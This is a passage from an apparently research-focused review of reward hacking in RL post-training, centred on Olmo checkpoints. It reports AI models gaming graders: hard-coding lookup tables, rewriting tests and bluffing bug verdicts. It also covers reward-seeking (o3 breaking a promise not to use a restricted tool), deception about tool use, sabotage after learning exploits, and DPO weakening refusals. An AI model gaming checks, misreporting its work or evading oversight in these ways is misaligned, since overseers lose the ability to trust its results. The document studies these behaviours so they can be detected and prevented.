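Ettinger and colleagues ran the same control on the Olmo 3 base model, and its scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark they tested. They take this as evidence that they had removed the benchmark questions from the training data.

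Mao, Yu and colleagues complicate this explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). They took checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's base training and ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on each, using newly generated school arithmetic and either correct or random rewards.

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Mean gain with correct rewards | Mean gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
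| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly after the switch to more selective data | Large | 26.8 points |

The problems were new, so the model can't have memorized them. Mao and colleagues argue that random rewards can bring out abilities the model already has but rarely uses. In another experiment, they trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more, so the difference must lie in the models.

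The gains were erratic, though. In the last row, four of the eight runs account for most of the average gain, having risen from 13.5% accuracy to between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from that later part of training, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues also saw large gains from random rewards in Olmo 3 7B, late in the same part of its training. This conflicts with Ai2's result, but the experiments differ in several ways. Ai2 used benchmark questions and started from the finished base model. Chance may also explain some of the difference. If half the runs from a checkpoint improve greatly, a single run has an even chance of missing the effect. Ai2's result is still good evidence against widespread memorization of its benchmarks, but it doesn't show that random rewards never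 change an Olmo model.

#### Using the control for exploits

Suppose lookup tables make up 1% of a model's answers before reinforcement learning and 40% after 300 steps with the weak grader, but stay near 1% in five runs with random rewards. The weak grader's rewards must have driven the rise, because training on the same kind of questions with random rewards did not produce one. If lookup tables also became common in the runs with random rewards, training itself would explain at least part of the rise. If they became common in only one of the five, drift would be the more likely explanation.

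This control can't show where the original 1% came from. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but the questions, the prompt and the model's own tendencies still provide information. In one experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A model trained with random rewards could still improve at arithmetic if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, but it barely changed if the whole prompt was random.

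The control needs to be slightly different for OlmoRL, which discards groups with identical rewards. If coin tosses set the rewards, all eight match less than 1% of the time, so the model would train on many very easy or very hard questions that the real run skipped. A better approach is to score the answers with the real grader and then shuffle the rewards within each group. This keeps the same kinds of questions and the same rewards in each group, but breaks the link between each reward and the answer that earned it.

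### Tracing a behavior to individual preference pairs

When checkpoints suggest that a behavior began during DPO, researchers can try to find the preference pairs responsible. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this before any training, developed at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognizable concept. Researchers group related features, such as those for refusals, and check whether they are more active in preferred or rejected answers.

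Let $u_i$ be the amount by which a group of features is more active in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. For a cluster $B$ of similar pairs, they calculate

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{i\in B}(u_i)-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B}(u_i).$$

Subtracting the average for all other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. A large negative value for refusal features means the pairs in that cluster discourage refusals more than the rest of the data.

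Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's SFT and DPO data and compared the predictions with how the model changed during DPO. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much features changed. For behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%.

The method predicted that DPO would weaken refusals of harmful requests, and it did in both Olmo and Llama models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one of the responsible pairs, in which the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a dealer. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. When Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the training objective to counter this effect, the models refused more harmful requests and kept much of DPO's improvement on benchmarks. *Where do LLM values come from* also found that DPO made Olmo 3 7B Instruct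 less safe. Ai2's average safety score for that model rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 during DPO, so an average can hide such a change.

Ai2 attributes the success of this work to its open data and checkpoints, and the refusal result does depend on having the individual preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a similar study of OLMo 2 7B, which had also become more willing to comply with some harmful requests during DPO. Removing the suspect pairs and retraining cut the behavior by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%.

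Removing data doesn't always work so well. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out pairs that encouraged an odd genre of fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data, so the remaining pairs may have strengthened a habit that SFT had already taught. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests four kinds of filtering method on SFT data, retraining an OLMo model without the most suspect examples and comparing the result with that of removing examples at random. The results were disappointing.

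#### Could this method trace an exploit?

The model's features could probably help identify the preference pairs that taught the exploit, if the exploit came from DPO and the features distinguish it from honest code. They may not, because a lookup table consists of ordinary code, and the features it activates might also respond to honest programs with many fixed values. Researchers could instead label exploits and honest answers with a strict check, then train a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's internal activity. They could run the classifier over the preference pairs and retrain without those it flagged.

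The method doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, though Goodfire plans to extend it to that stage and to SFT. A researcher who saved the answers from a fork could make similar comparisons within each group of eight, using rewarded answers in place of preferred ones. These comparisons could show which habits the grader was rewarding, perhaps before those habits became common.

If the base model already wrote the exploit, researchers can look for the source in its training text. Ai2 describes a study of Olmo 3 that uses influence functions, which estimate how much each document affected a particular answer. Confirming such an estimate for an exploit would require retraining the model without those documents. Pretraining the 32B model, including the later parts of base training, took Ai2 about 47 days, so most researchers could not repeat all of it. The part of base training with instructions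 and worked reasoning took only about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that part would cost up to about $74,000, not counting any later stages.

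## Whether an exploit shows that the model pursues reward

Even if control runs show that a weak grader caused lookup tables to spread in an Olmo fork, the model could have learned either of two quite different things.

A model that exploits its grader may have learned a trick without pursuing reward. Training may have made it likely to write a lookup table of the expected outputs when a question comes with visible tests, much as training might make it likely to open with a certain phrase. The model needs no concept of a grader to do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

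The model may instead have become a reward-seeker, which works out what will score well and does that. Such a model writes lookup tables because they score well on weak tests, and would write something else if a different grader scored that higher.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations produce the same reward curve and the same hacking gap, so they have to be told apart by changing the situation.

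| Change | Learned trick | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The grader stops accepting lookup tables | The model keeps writing them until training makes them rarer | The model stops once it realizes that they no longer score |
| The model learns that the grader prefers something else | Lookup tables stay about as common | The model switches to what the grader prefers, even if users want the opposite |
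| Nothing grades the answer | Lookup tables continue wherever the question looks familiar | The reason for writing them is gone, and what replaces it is hard to predict |

All of these tests can mislead. A model that pursues reward will behave as before if it hasn't noticed that the grader changed. It may also believe it is being graded when it isn't, because a model can't easily tell a real request from a training question.

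A model's motive could also lie between repeating a memorized trick and pursuing reward. It could have a broad habit of cheating on tests, which need not involve any thought of reward. Such a habit can explain why Khalifa and colleagues' models went from overwriting a test file to hard-coding outputs, while a single memorized trick can't. A model could also treat passing tests as the whole point of programming, in which case it would keep gaming them even after learning that they no longer affected its score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and that they carry different risks.

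### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The obvious experiment is to tell the model in the prompt what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, with a stray block of data in the prompt indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But capable models can recognize this kind of setup. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, which might itself have been an attempt to score well.

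Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all describe a world in which some claim is true. One claim was that OpenAI's grader prefers Python list comprehensions to for-loops, which build the same list in more lines. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy the behavior from them.

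Teaching a model one belief about what the grader wants is not enough to test whether it pursues reward. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law favored comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. An ordinary helpful model could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader wants.

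So they set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that another party $D$, such as users, prefers the opposite, written $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the model writes comprehensions 70% of the time when the grader prefers them and 40% of the time when users do, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. Each copy of the model trains on about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, about each party's preference, for a total of about 20 million tokens.

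The researchers first tried this on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favored party in all three.

#### What happened during o3's training

They then applied it to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

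The largest effect came from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
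|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage is based on about 300 answers, so sampling error can't explain a difference this large. The late checkpoint's 87% was also close to its rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed the model's behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. We would expect this if the model already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing.

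Someone reading the models' reasoning would probably have missed the change. In the researchers' own reward-seeking tests, transcripts from the two checkpoints mentioned graders at almost the same rate (30% to 32%).

The method also gives the most direct evidence on whether exploits and reward-seeking occur together. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit graders. That version's average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, which Redwood had already judged to have absorbed the habit less deeply. Training a model to exploit graders can evidently make it more of a reward-seeker, but how much depends on the model and on how thoroughly it learns to exploit.

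#### How far to trust the gap

The o3 result comes from a single training run. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and all the tests involved coding or similar work. The published error bars cover variation between sampled answers but not between repeated fine-tuning runs.

Late checkpoints might also be better at absorbing the documents, or at recalling them while they work. If the early checkpoint already slightly favored the grader, better recall would widen that gap even if the model's priorities stayed the same. The flat gaps between other parties don't rule this out, because a model that weighs users and leadership equally will show no gap however well it remembers what each prefers. Højmark and colleagues report that recall stayed low in some environments. Measuring recall at every checkpoint would help distinguish better recall from a change in priorities.

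The documents can have side effects too. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because training on them made honesty more salient. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss a model's tendency to exploit graders can raise or lower that tendency, even without showing any examples. Comparing two copies of the model that were both trained on documents about graders removes much of this effect, but not the effect of any difference in how persuasively the documents describe each party.

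Finally, a large gap doesn't show why a model pursues a high score. The model might pursue it for its own sake, or to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the same researchers ask whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, and they think the case for this is strongest when models use reward as a means to something else.

### The same test on Olmo

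In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and reports that the effect did not replicate. The researcher did the work during a course in AI safety research and published it on December 4, 2026. The documents, fine-tuned models and evaluation outputs are all public.

This failure to replicate is the most relevant evidence so far on Olmo's motives, and it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces a reward-seeker. It doesn't show that Olmo's exploits are tricks, because it could have other causes. For example, Olmo may not represent its grader clearly enough for documents to give it a preference about the grader, or the effect of reinforcement learning may have been too small for the test to detect.

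A larger version of the experiment could address both possibilities:

1. **Rewrite the documents.** Olmo's grader belongs to Ai2, so documents about OpenAI's grader might teach it nothing about its own. The parties should be Ai2's grader, people who use Olmo, and Ai2's staff.
2. **Use three checkpoints.** The DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think 32B and steps 750 and 2,300 of the reinforcement learning run would cover the stretch in which the model began taking shortcuts on the train puzzles.
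3. **Train the copies.** For each checkpoint, set the grader against users, and users against Ai2's staff as a control. With both versions of each conflict and three repeats, that makes 36 copies.
4. **Check the beliefs.** Ask every copy what each party prefers, both directly and in the middle of a coding task.
5. **Include a known reward-seeker.** Train one Olmo model to please its grader. If the method finds no gap there, finding none elsewhere means little.

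The document training would take little compute. At 20 million tokens per copy, it totals 720 million tokens, or perhaps 100 hours on one H100. Sampling would take more, since 300 answers of 10,000 tokens from each copy add up to over 100 million generated tokens. Pooling the three repeats gives 900 answers per condition. If about half the programs have the feature, the change in the gap from one checkpoint to another would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, before allowing for differences between repeats. A rise like the one in the o3 honesty test would be easy to see, but a rise of 5 points could easily be missed.

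Testing whether learning an exploit makes Olmo seek reward would require training forks from the same starting point, like the pair that Helff and colleagues trained with weak and strict graders. Researchers could also use the train puzzles to test the exploit itself, by teaching one copy of the weak-grader model that the grader accepts lists of trains while users want a rule, and teaching another copy the reverse.

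| Comparison | Result that favors a learned trick | Result that favors reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Grader against users, across the three checkpoints | The gap stays flat | The gap grows, and recall of the documents doesn't |
| Weak-grader fork against strict-grader fork, on coding style | Similar gaps, despite very different exploit rates | A clearly larger gap in the weak-grader fork |
| Weak-grader fork on train puzzles, after learning what the grader accepts | Equally many lists in both copies | Far fewer lists in the copy that believes the grader wants a rule |

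The comparison on coding style is the hardest to pass, because nothing in the train puzzles rewards a preference for comprehensions. The comparison on train puzzles is easier, since a model could pass it by seeking reward only on puzzles. Højmark and colleagues count this as reward-seeking, because they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks.

Open weights also allow researchers to study the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which simple classifiers reading this activity distinguished more exploitable environments from less exploitable ones. The distinction grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on Olmo's checkpoints, and they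 would avoid the side effects of documents.

#### Why mentions of graders aren't enough

An easier approach would be to count how often Olmo mentions tests or graders. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which Olmo 3.1 Think 32B wrote about twice as often as Olmo 3 Think 32B that it might be under test. That increase alone doesn't show that Olmo 3.1's longer reinforcement learning run made it care more about its score.

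But training can spread a habit that does nothing to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the change in the average of a trait $z$ is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of answers mention a grader, and training multiplies the probability of those by 1.2 and leaves the rest at 1. The average of $w$ is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.018, so the share of answers that mention a grader rises to about 11.8%. It doesn't matter why those answers did better. Perhaps longer reasoning is more accurate and also more likely to wander onto the subject of tests.

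A toy experiment in the same paper shows the effect. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers added an irrelevant trait that tended to accompany good actions, and the trait spread. When it tended to accompany poor actions instead, it became rarer, and a trait that no action had could not spread at all. Olmo's tendency to mention tests could likewise have grown because it accompanied rewarded behavior, which would fit vigji's result.

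### Does varied training help or hurt?

If reward-seeking emerges in some runs, the mix of tasks may be part of the reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

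Suppose a training run can reward at most 1,000 answers. If every question comes from one environment, a trick that works only there could earn reward up to 1,000 times, and so could a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. With 20 equally common environments, a trick specific to one of them could earn reward at most 50 times, but the general strategy could still earn it up to 1,000 times.

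However, the general strategy of seeking reward probably starts out much rarer, so a head start may still determine which strategy wins. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor each time. The toy model doesn't estimate how rare reward-seeking is in a real DPO checkpoint.

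Ettinger and colleagues think mixing tasks reduced over-optimization in Ai2's training, which seems to point the other way. But mixing could reduce exploits, by giving a model less practice with each local trick or by including a chat judge that penalizes bare keywords, without discouraging the model from working out which grader it faces. If anything, mixing makes identifying the grader more useful, because a constraint grader, a set of code tests and a judge reward different things.

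A mixed run could therefore produce a model that exploits its graders less often but pursues reward more strongly. The opposite is also possible, because Ai2's four kinds of task are easy to tell apart and a model might learn separate habits for each without any general idea of reward. Four environments is also a small number for this argument.

Ai2's comparison of single-task and mixed runs is close to the experiment needed to find out. A researcher would repeat it with equal computing time and measure both the hacking gap and the grader gap in each run, because measuring only exploits could make mixing look safer than it is. If van der Weij and colleagues and Ai2 are both right, the mixed run will have the smaller hacking gap and the larger grader gap. If both gaps are smaller in the mixed run, the prediction fails at this degree of variety.

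### Wider misbehavior after learning an exploit

Some models that learn to exploit a grader begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. The best-known demonstration is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They gave a model knowledge of possible exploits, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned the exploits, and it also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage work it had been given.

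We wouldn't expect this from a model that had only learned a trick for coding tests. It doesn't clearly follow from reward-seeking either, because sabotage earned the model nothing from the graders it had trained against. A more natural reading is that the model learned something broader about what kind of system it was. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still learned the exploits, but using them was no longer disobedient. This remedy is known as inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues consider it only partial and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behavior.

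Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed up the Anthropic study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, without access to a company's production training. As the "(Some)" in the title suggests, their work shouldn't be treated as a full replication. They released their code and some of the models' checkpoints and answers, so others can examine how far the misbehavior spread.

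An OpenAI experiment gives less support to the idea that exploits corrupt a model in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model from the o3-mini family learned to hack unit tests during reinforcement learning but still showed 0% misalignment on the main test. It became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a baseline model became less so. Dishonesty about tools is much closer to faking a test result than sabotage is, so the habit seems to have spread only to similar behavior.

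The choice of model may matter as much as the exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less exploitation than the researchers expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize exploitation from one problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, the gpt-oss models generalized it much more readily. The large grader gap in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b may therefore be partly due to the model family, and an Olmo model trained on the same exploits might respond differently.

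Forks of Olmo could help explain these differences. A researcher could train two forks with the same weak grader, tell one of them in every prompt that any answer the grader accepts is fine, and then test both for the grader gap and for deception on unrelated tasks. If both forks learned equally many exploits but only the one without permission became deceptive, the exploits alone would not explain the deception. If both also showed the same large grader gap, reward-seeking would not explain it either.

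## How far results from 7B and 32B models carry

Most controlled experiments on grader exploitation have used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The leading companies' models are more capable, go through far more reinforcement learning and do longer tasks, so findings from OLMo-sized models may not hold for them.

### Why more ability could help or hurt

A weak model may never write an exploit that takes skill, such as a replacement test file that runs without errors. A stronger model can write more kinds of exploit, but its honest attempts also succeed more often, so exploits have a smaller advantage over them.

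Both effects appear in Helff and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which answered the same 1,000 train puzzles as the Olmo models (250 per difficulty level).

| Model | Solved: easy | Solved: hard | Shortcuts: easy | Shortcuts: hard | Shortcuts: all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 100% | 44% | 1 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 98% | 23% | 0 | 18 | 32 |
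| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 85% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 74% | 3% | 37 | 184 | 368 |

GPT-5, the most capable of the three GPT-5 models, took 4 shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano, the least capable, took 368. Within GPT-5 mini, however, more reasoning effort raised both the score and the number of shortcuts. Olmo 3 32B solved only 2% of the hard puzzles but took no shortcuts, so frequent failure isn't enough to produce them.

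Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models take shortcuts more easily because they have a weaker grasp of the task. This may be right, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes or training methods, so nano may have had different training tasks or learned from a larger model's answers.

The puzzles were also harder for nano than for GPT-5, but difficulty can't fully explain why nano took more shortcuts. Nano solved 74% of the easy puzzles and took 37 shortcuts on them, while GPT-5 solved only 50% of the hard puzzles and took one. The rest of the difference could come from size or training. For much the same reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about scale from exploit rates across models.

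Other comparisons of finished models don't settle whether more capable models exploit tests more or less. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger models have a smaller gap between visible and held-out tests on long coding tasks, though even the strongest have some gap. Part of that trend may be due to stronger models making fewer honest mistakes. Gabor and colleagues found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models exploited tests less, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems. The developer's training may matter more than the model's ability.

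Training models of several sizes against the same grader gives better evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder models and programming tests that had three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything. By the end of training, the 1.5B model exploited the tests in 8% of its answers, the 7B model in 48% and the 14B model in 65%.

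Those exploits take some programming skill, but model size may make no difference when an exploit takes little skill. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and often credited a criterion that the answer only half met. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes.

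### When bluffing pays better than trying

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) predicts when training will teach a model to bluff, using a success rate that researchers can measure beforehand. In one of its tasks, the model decides whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of $r$ if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives $b$ without any check, so it can bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still receive $b$.

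Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers in a group are bluffs and that an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The expected advantage of a bluff is

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr).$$

Training favors honest attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. The formula uses the same kind of advantage as OlmoRL.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When $pr/b$ was above 1 before training, no run ended in collapse, which they define as answering at most 20% of the relevant questions honestly.

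When the ratio started below 1, training against the checker could still lift it above 1 by making honest attempts succeed more often, provided this happened before bluffs crowded them out. In one setting, all four runs that started at 0.95 became less honest at first and then recovered, while the runs that started at 0.80 collapsed. Other runs rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so that improving earned no extra reward. All nine of these runs that started below the threshold collapsed.

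The comparison leaves out programs without bugs, for which "correct" is the right answer. Learning to give that answer can spill over to buggy programs. The fuller condition for a training step to make the model more honest is

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted toward questions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the spillover. The spillover is large at first and then fades. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models nearly stopped giving honest verdicts on buggy programs and then began to recover. An onset rule that requires two high readings in a row could record an onset during such a dip, even if the model later returned to honest work.

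Increasing the reward for honest attempts also helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

#### What this implies for onset at other scales

The weak grader for the train puzzles gives the same reward for a list as for a rule, so $r=b$ and the ratio is $p$. Any model that sometimes fails is below the threshold, whatever its size. But how strongly training favors lists depends on how often the model fails. In a group of eight with one list and a full reward of 1, the list's expected advantage is $\tfrac{7}{8}(1-p)$.

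| Puzzles the model solves honestly | Expected advantage of one list |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

A model that solves nearly every puzzle would learn to write lists slowly, if at all, but could learn much faster on harder puzzles. The step at which a 7B model starts exploiting its grader is therefore a poor guide to when a larger model would. It would be better to base predictions on the larger model's own success rate and how often it already writes the exploit.

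This prediction is still speculative for large models. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights for at most 200 steps, and they describe larger scales as untested. Their formula also covers only bluffs that the model already writes, so it can't predict when a model will discover an exploit it has almost never tried.

### How much more reinforcement learning companies do

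Nathan Lambert, first author on *Tülu 3*, left Ai2 in 2026 and now heads Trillium Labs. His *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. In that estimate, the share for pretraining falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training (the stages after pretraining) rises from 5% to 55%.

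Olmo 3's split between pretraining and post-training is very different. If Ai2 used 1,024 GPUs throughout the 32B model's 47 days of base training, that training took about 1.2 million GPU-hours. Olmo 3.1's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning took about a tenth as much. In the estimate for the two companies, post-training takes about eight times as much computing as pretraining. The comparison is rough because that estimate covers many models and experiments, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

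A short run can end before exploitation begins. Beigi and colleagues' 14B model began exploiting its tests at a sustained rate around step 164, so a 150-step run would have shown little exploitation. Olmo 3.1's shortcuts, which appeared only after extended training, may be another example.

Researchers can shorten the wait for an exploit to appear by adding examples of it to the SFT data, as Lyu and colleagues did, and then test whether reinforcement learning makes it spread. This can show how a known exploit would develop over a long run, but not which exploits a model would find on its own.

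### Too few repeats

Most results from Olmo models come from one run per setting, and chance matters a great deal near a threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two copies of a model at a ratio of 0.93, changing only the random seed. The copies looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one ended up honest. A developer that can afford only one run of its largest model faces the same uncertainty.

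More repeats would narrow the uncertainty for Olmo, but large effects already replicate well across seeds. Moya and colleagues used five seeds in their digit task. Wu and Tang also used five, and their models went back to rewriting their tests with every seed.

### Learning from other models

Olmo 3 learned partly from other models' answers, so an exploit that Olmo writes may reflect those models' training. This limits what Olmo can show about companies that train on their own models' answers.

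However, exploitation doesn't seem to be limited to one family of models. Beigi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train base models with 7 or 8 billion weights from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. All three ended with exploit rates between 45% and 50%. Researchers can also avoid most of the borrowed answers by starting from Olmo's base model, as Ai2 did for RL-Zero.

Companies' final models often learn from other models as well. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between Lambert and a former Ai2 colleague, describes a method that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and others use. The developer first trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using separate reinforcement learning for each. The final model then writes answers, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the relevant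 specialist.

With this method, an exploit could begin in the coding specialist and reach the final model by imitation. Someone who studied only the last stage would see the exploit spread even though no grader was rewarding it. Olmo has no such stage, so its checkpoints can't show how often this happens. But Olmo could also learn exploits by imitation, from its SFT data. Researchers could investigate both cases in the same way, by comparing the model before and after it learns from the data or the specialist.

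### Long tasks with tools

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning mostly rewards single answers, but companies increasingly train models on long tasks in which the model runs commands, reads the results and tries again. Lambert shows figures for a million attempts from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, which Lambert doesn't consider a frontier developer. Mathematics and science problems took a median of 7 minutes and one turn, compared with 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering tasks.

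Each turn gives a model another chance to try an exploit. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of trying a particular exploit at each turn, it would try it in about 2.5% of 249-turn attempts, or about 13 attempts in a batch of 512. With the same odds and batches of 512 single answers, the first case would take about 20 steps to appear on average. Tools also make new exploits possible, such as editing the tests or finding the answer in a file.

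An agent's memory may also matter. Roth and colleagues let models keep notes from one game to the next and found that a model that had started exploiting loopholes tended to continue. The models weren't trained between games, so this habit came from the notes, and testing a checkpoint on separate questions would miss it.

#### Does open agent training narrow the gap?

Lambert argues that complete post-training at the level of the leading companies is rapidly becoming less accessible to other researchers because of the resources it takes. Those demands come partly from longer tasks, heavy use of language models as graders, and monitoring. OpenAI has estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Lambert compares the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023 and says the problem can be solved with a lot of funding and commitment.

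Staff and organization matter too. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert says that Olmo 3's complexity already strained Ai2's organizational capacity and that its simple recipe is "not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing".

Open agent training can close part of the gap. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 2B to 27B to do tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. They adapted the Open Instruct code that Ai2 uses for Olmo and released their data, code and checkpoints. A typical run used eight H100 machines for one or two days, no more compute than one of the train puzzle runs. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) builds on the release. Ai2's DR Tulu 2 allows more tool calls per attempt than *Tmax*.

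The project also shows how common weak graders are in this kind of work. Before training, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review the tasks, which had been written by another language model. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that 76.4% had a check too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer. They then had it repair the tasks and dropped those it couldn't fix.

The 9B model scored 59.8% on a set of terminal tasks when Ivison and colleagues trained it on the original data and 65.6% when they trained it on the repaired data. They think the weak checks had probably let the model rely on shortcuts. This is plausible, but the repairs also addressed unclear and contradictory tasks, which could explain the difference without any exploits. Strictly checking answers from both runs would show how much exploitation contributed and would extend the comparison of weak and strict graders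 to long tasks.

This narrows the gap in task type more than in scale. The runs lasted 500 steps, and many early ones became unstable after about 300. Because the Qwen models' pretraining data is undisclosed, researchers also can't trace an exploit back to it, which they could do with an Olmo model trained on the same tasks.

### Which conclusions carry

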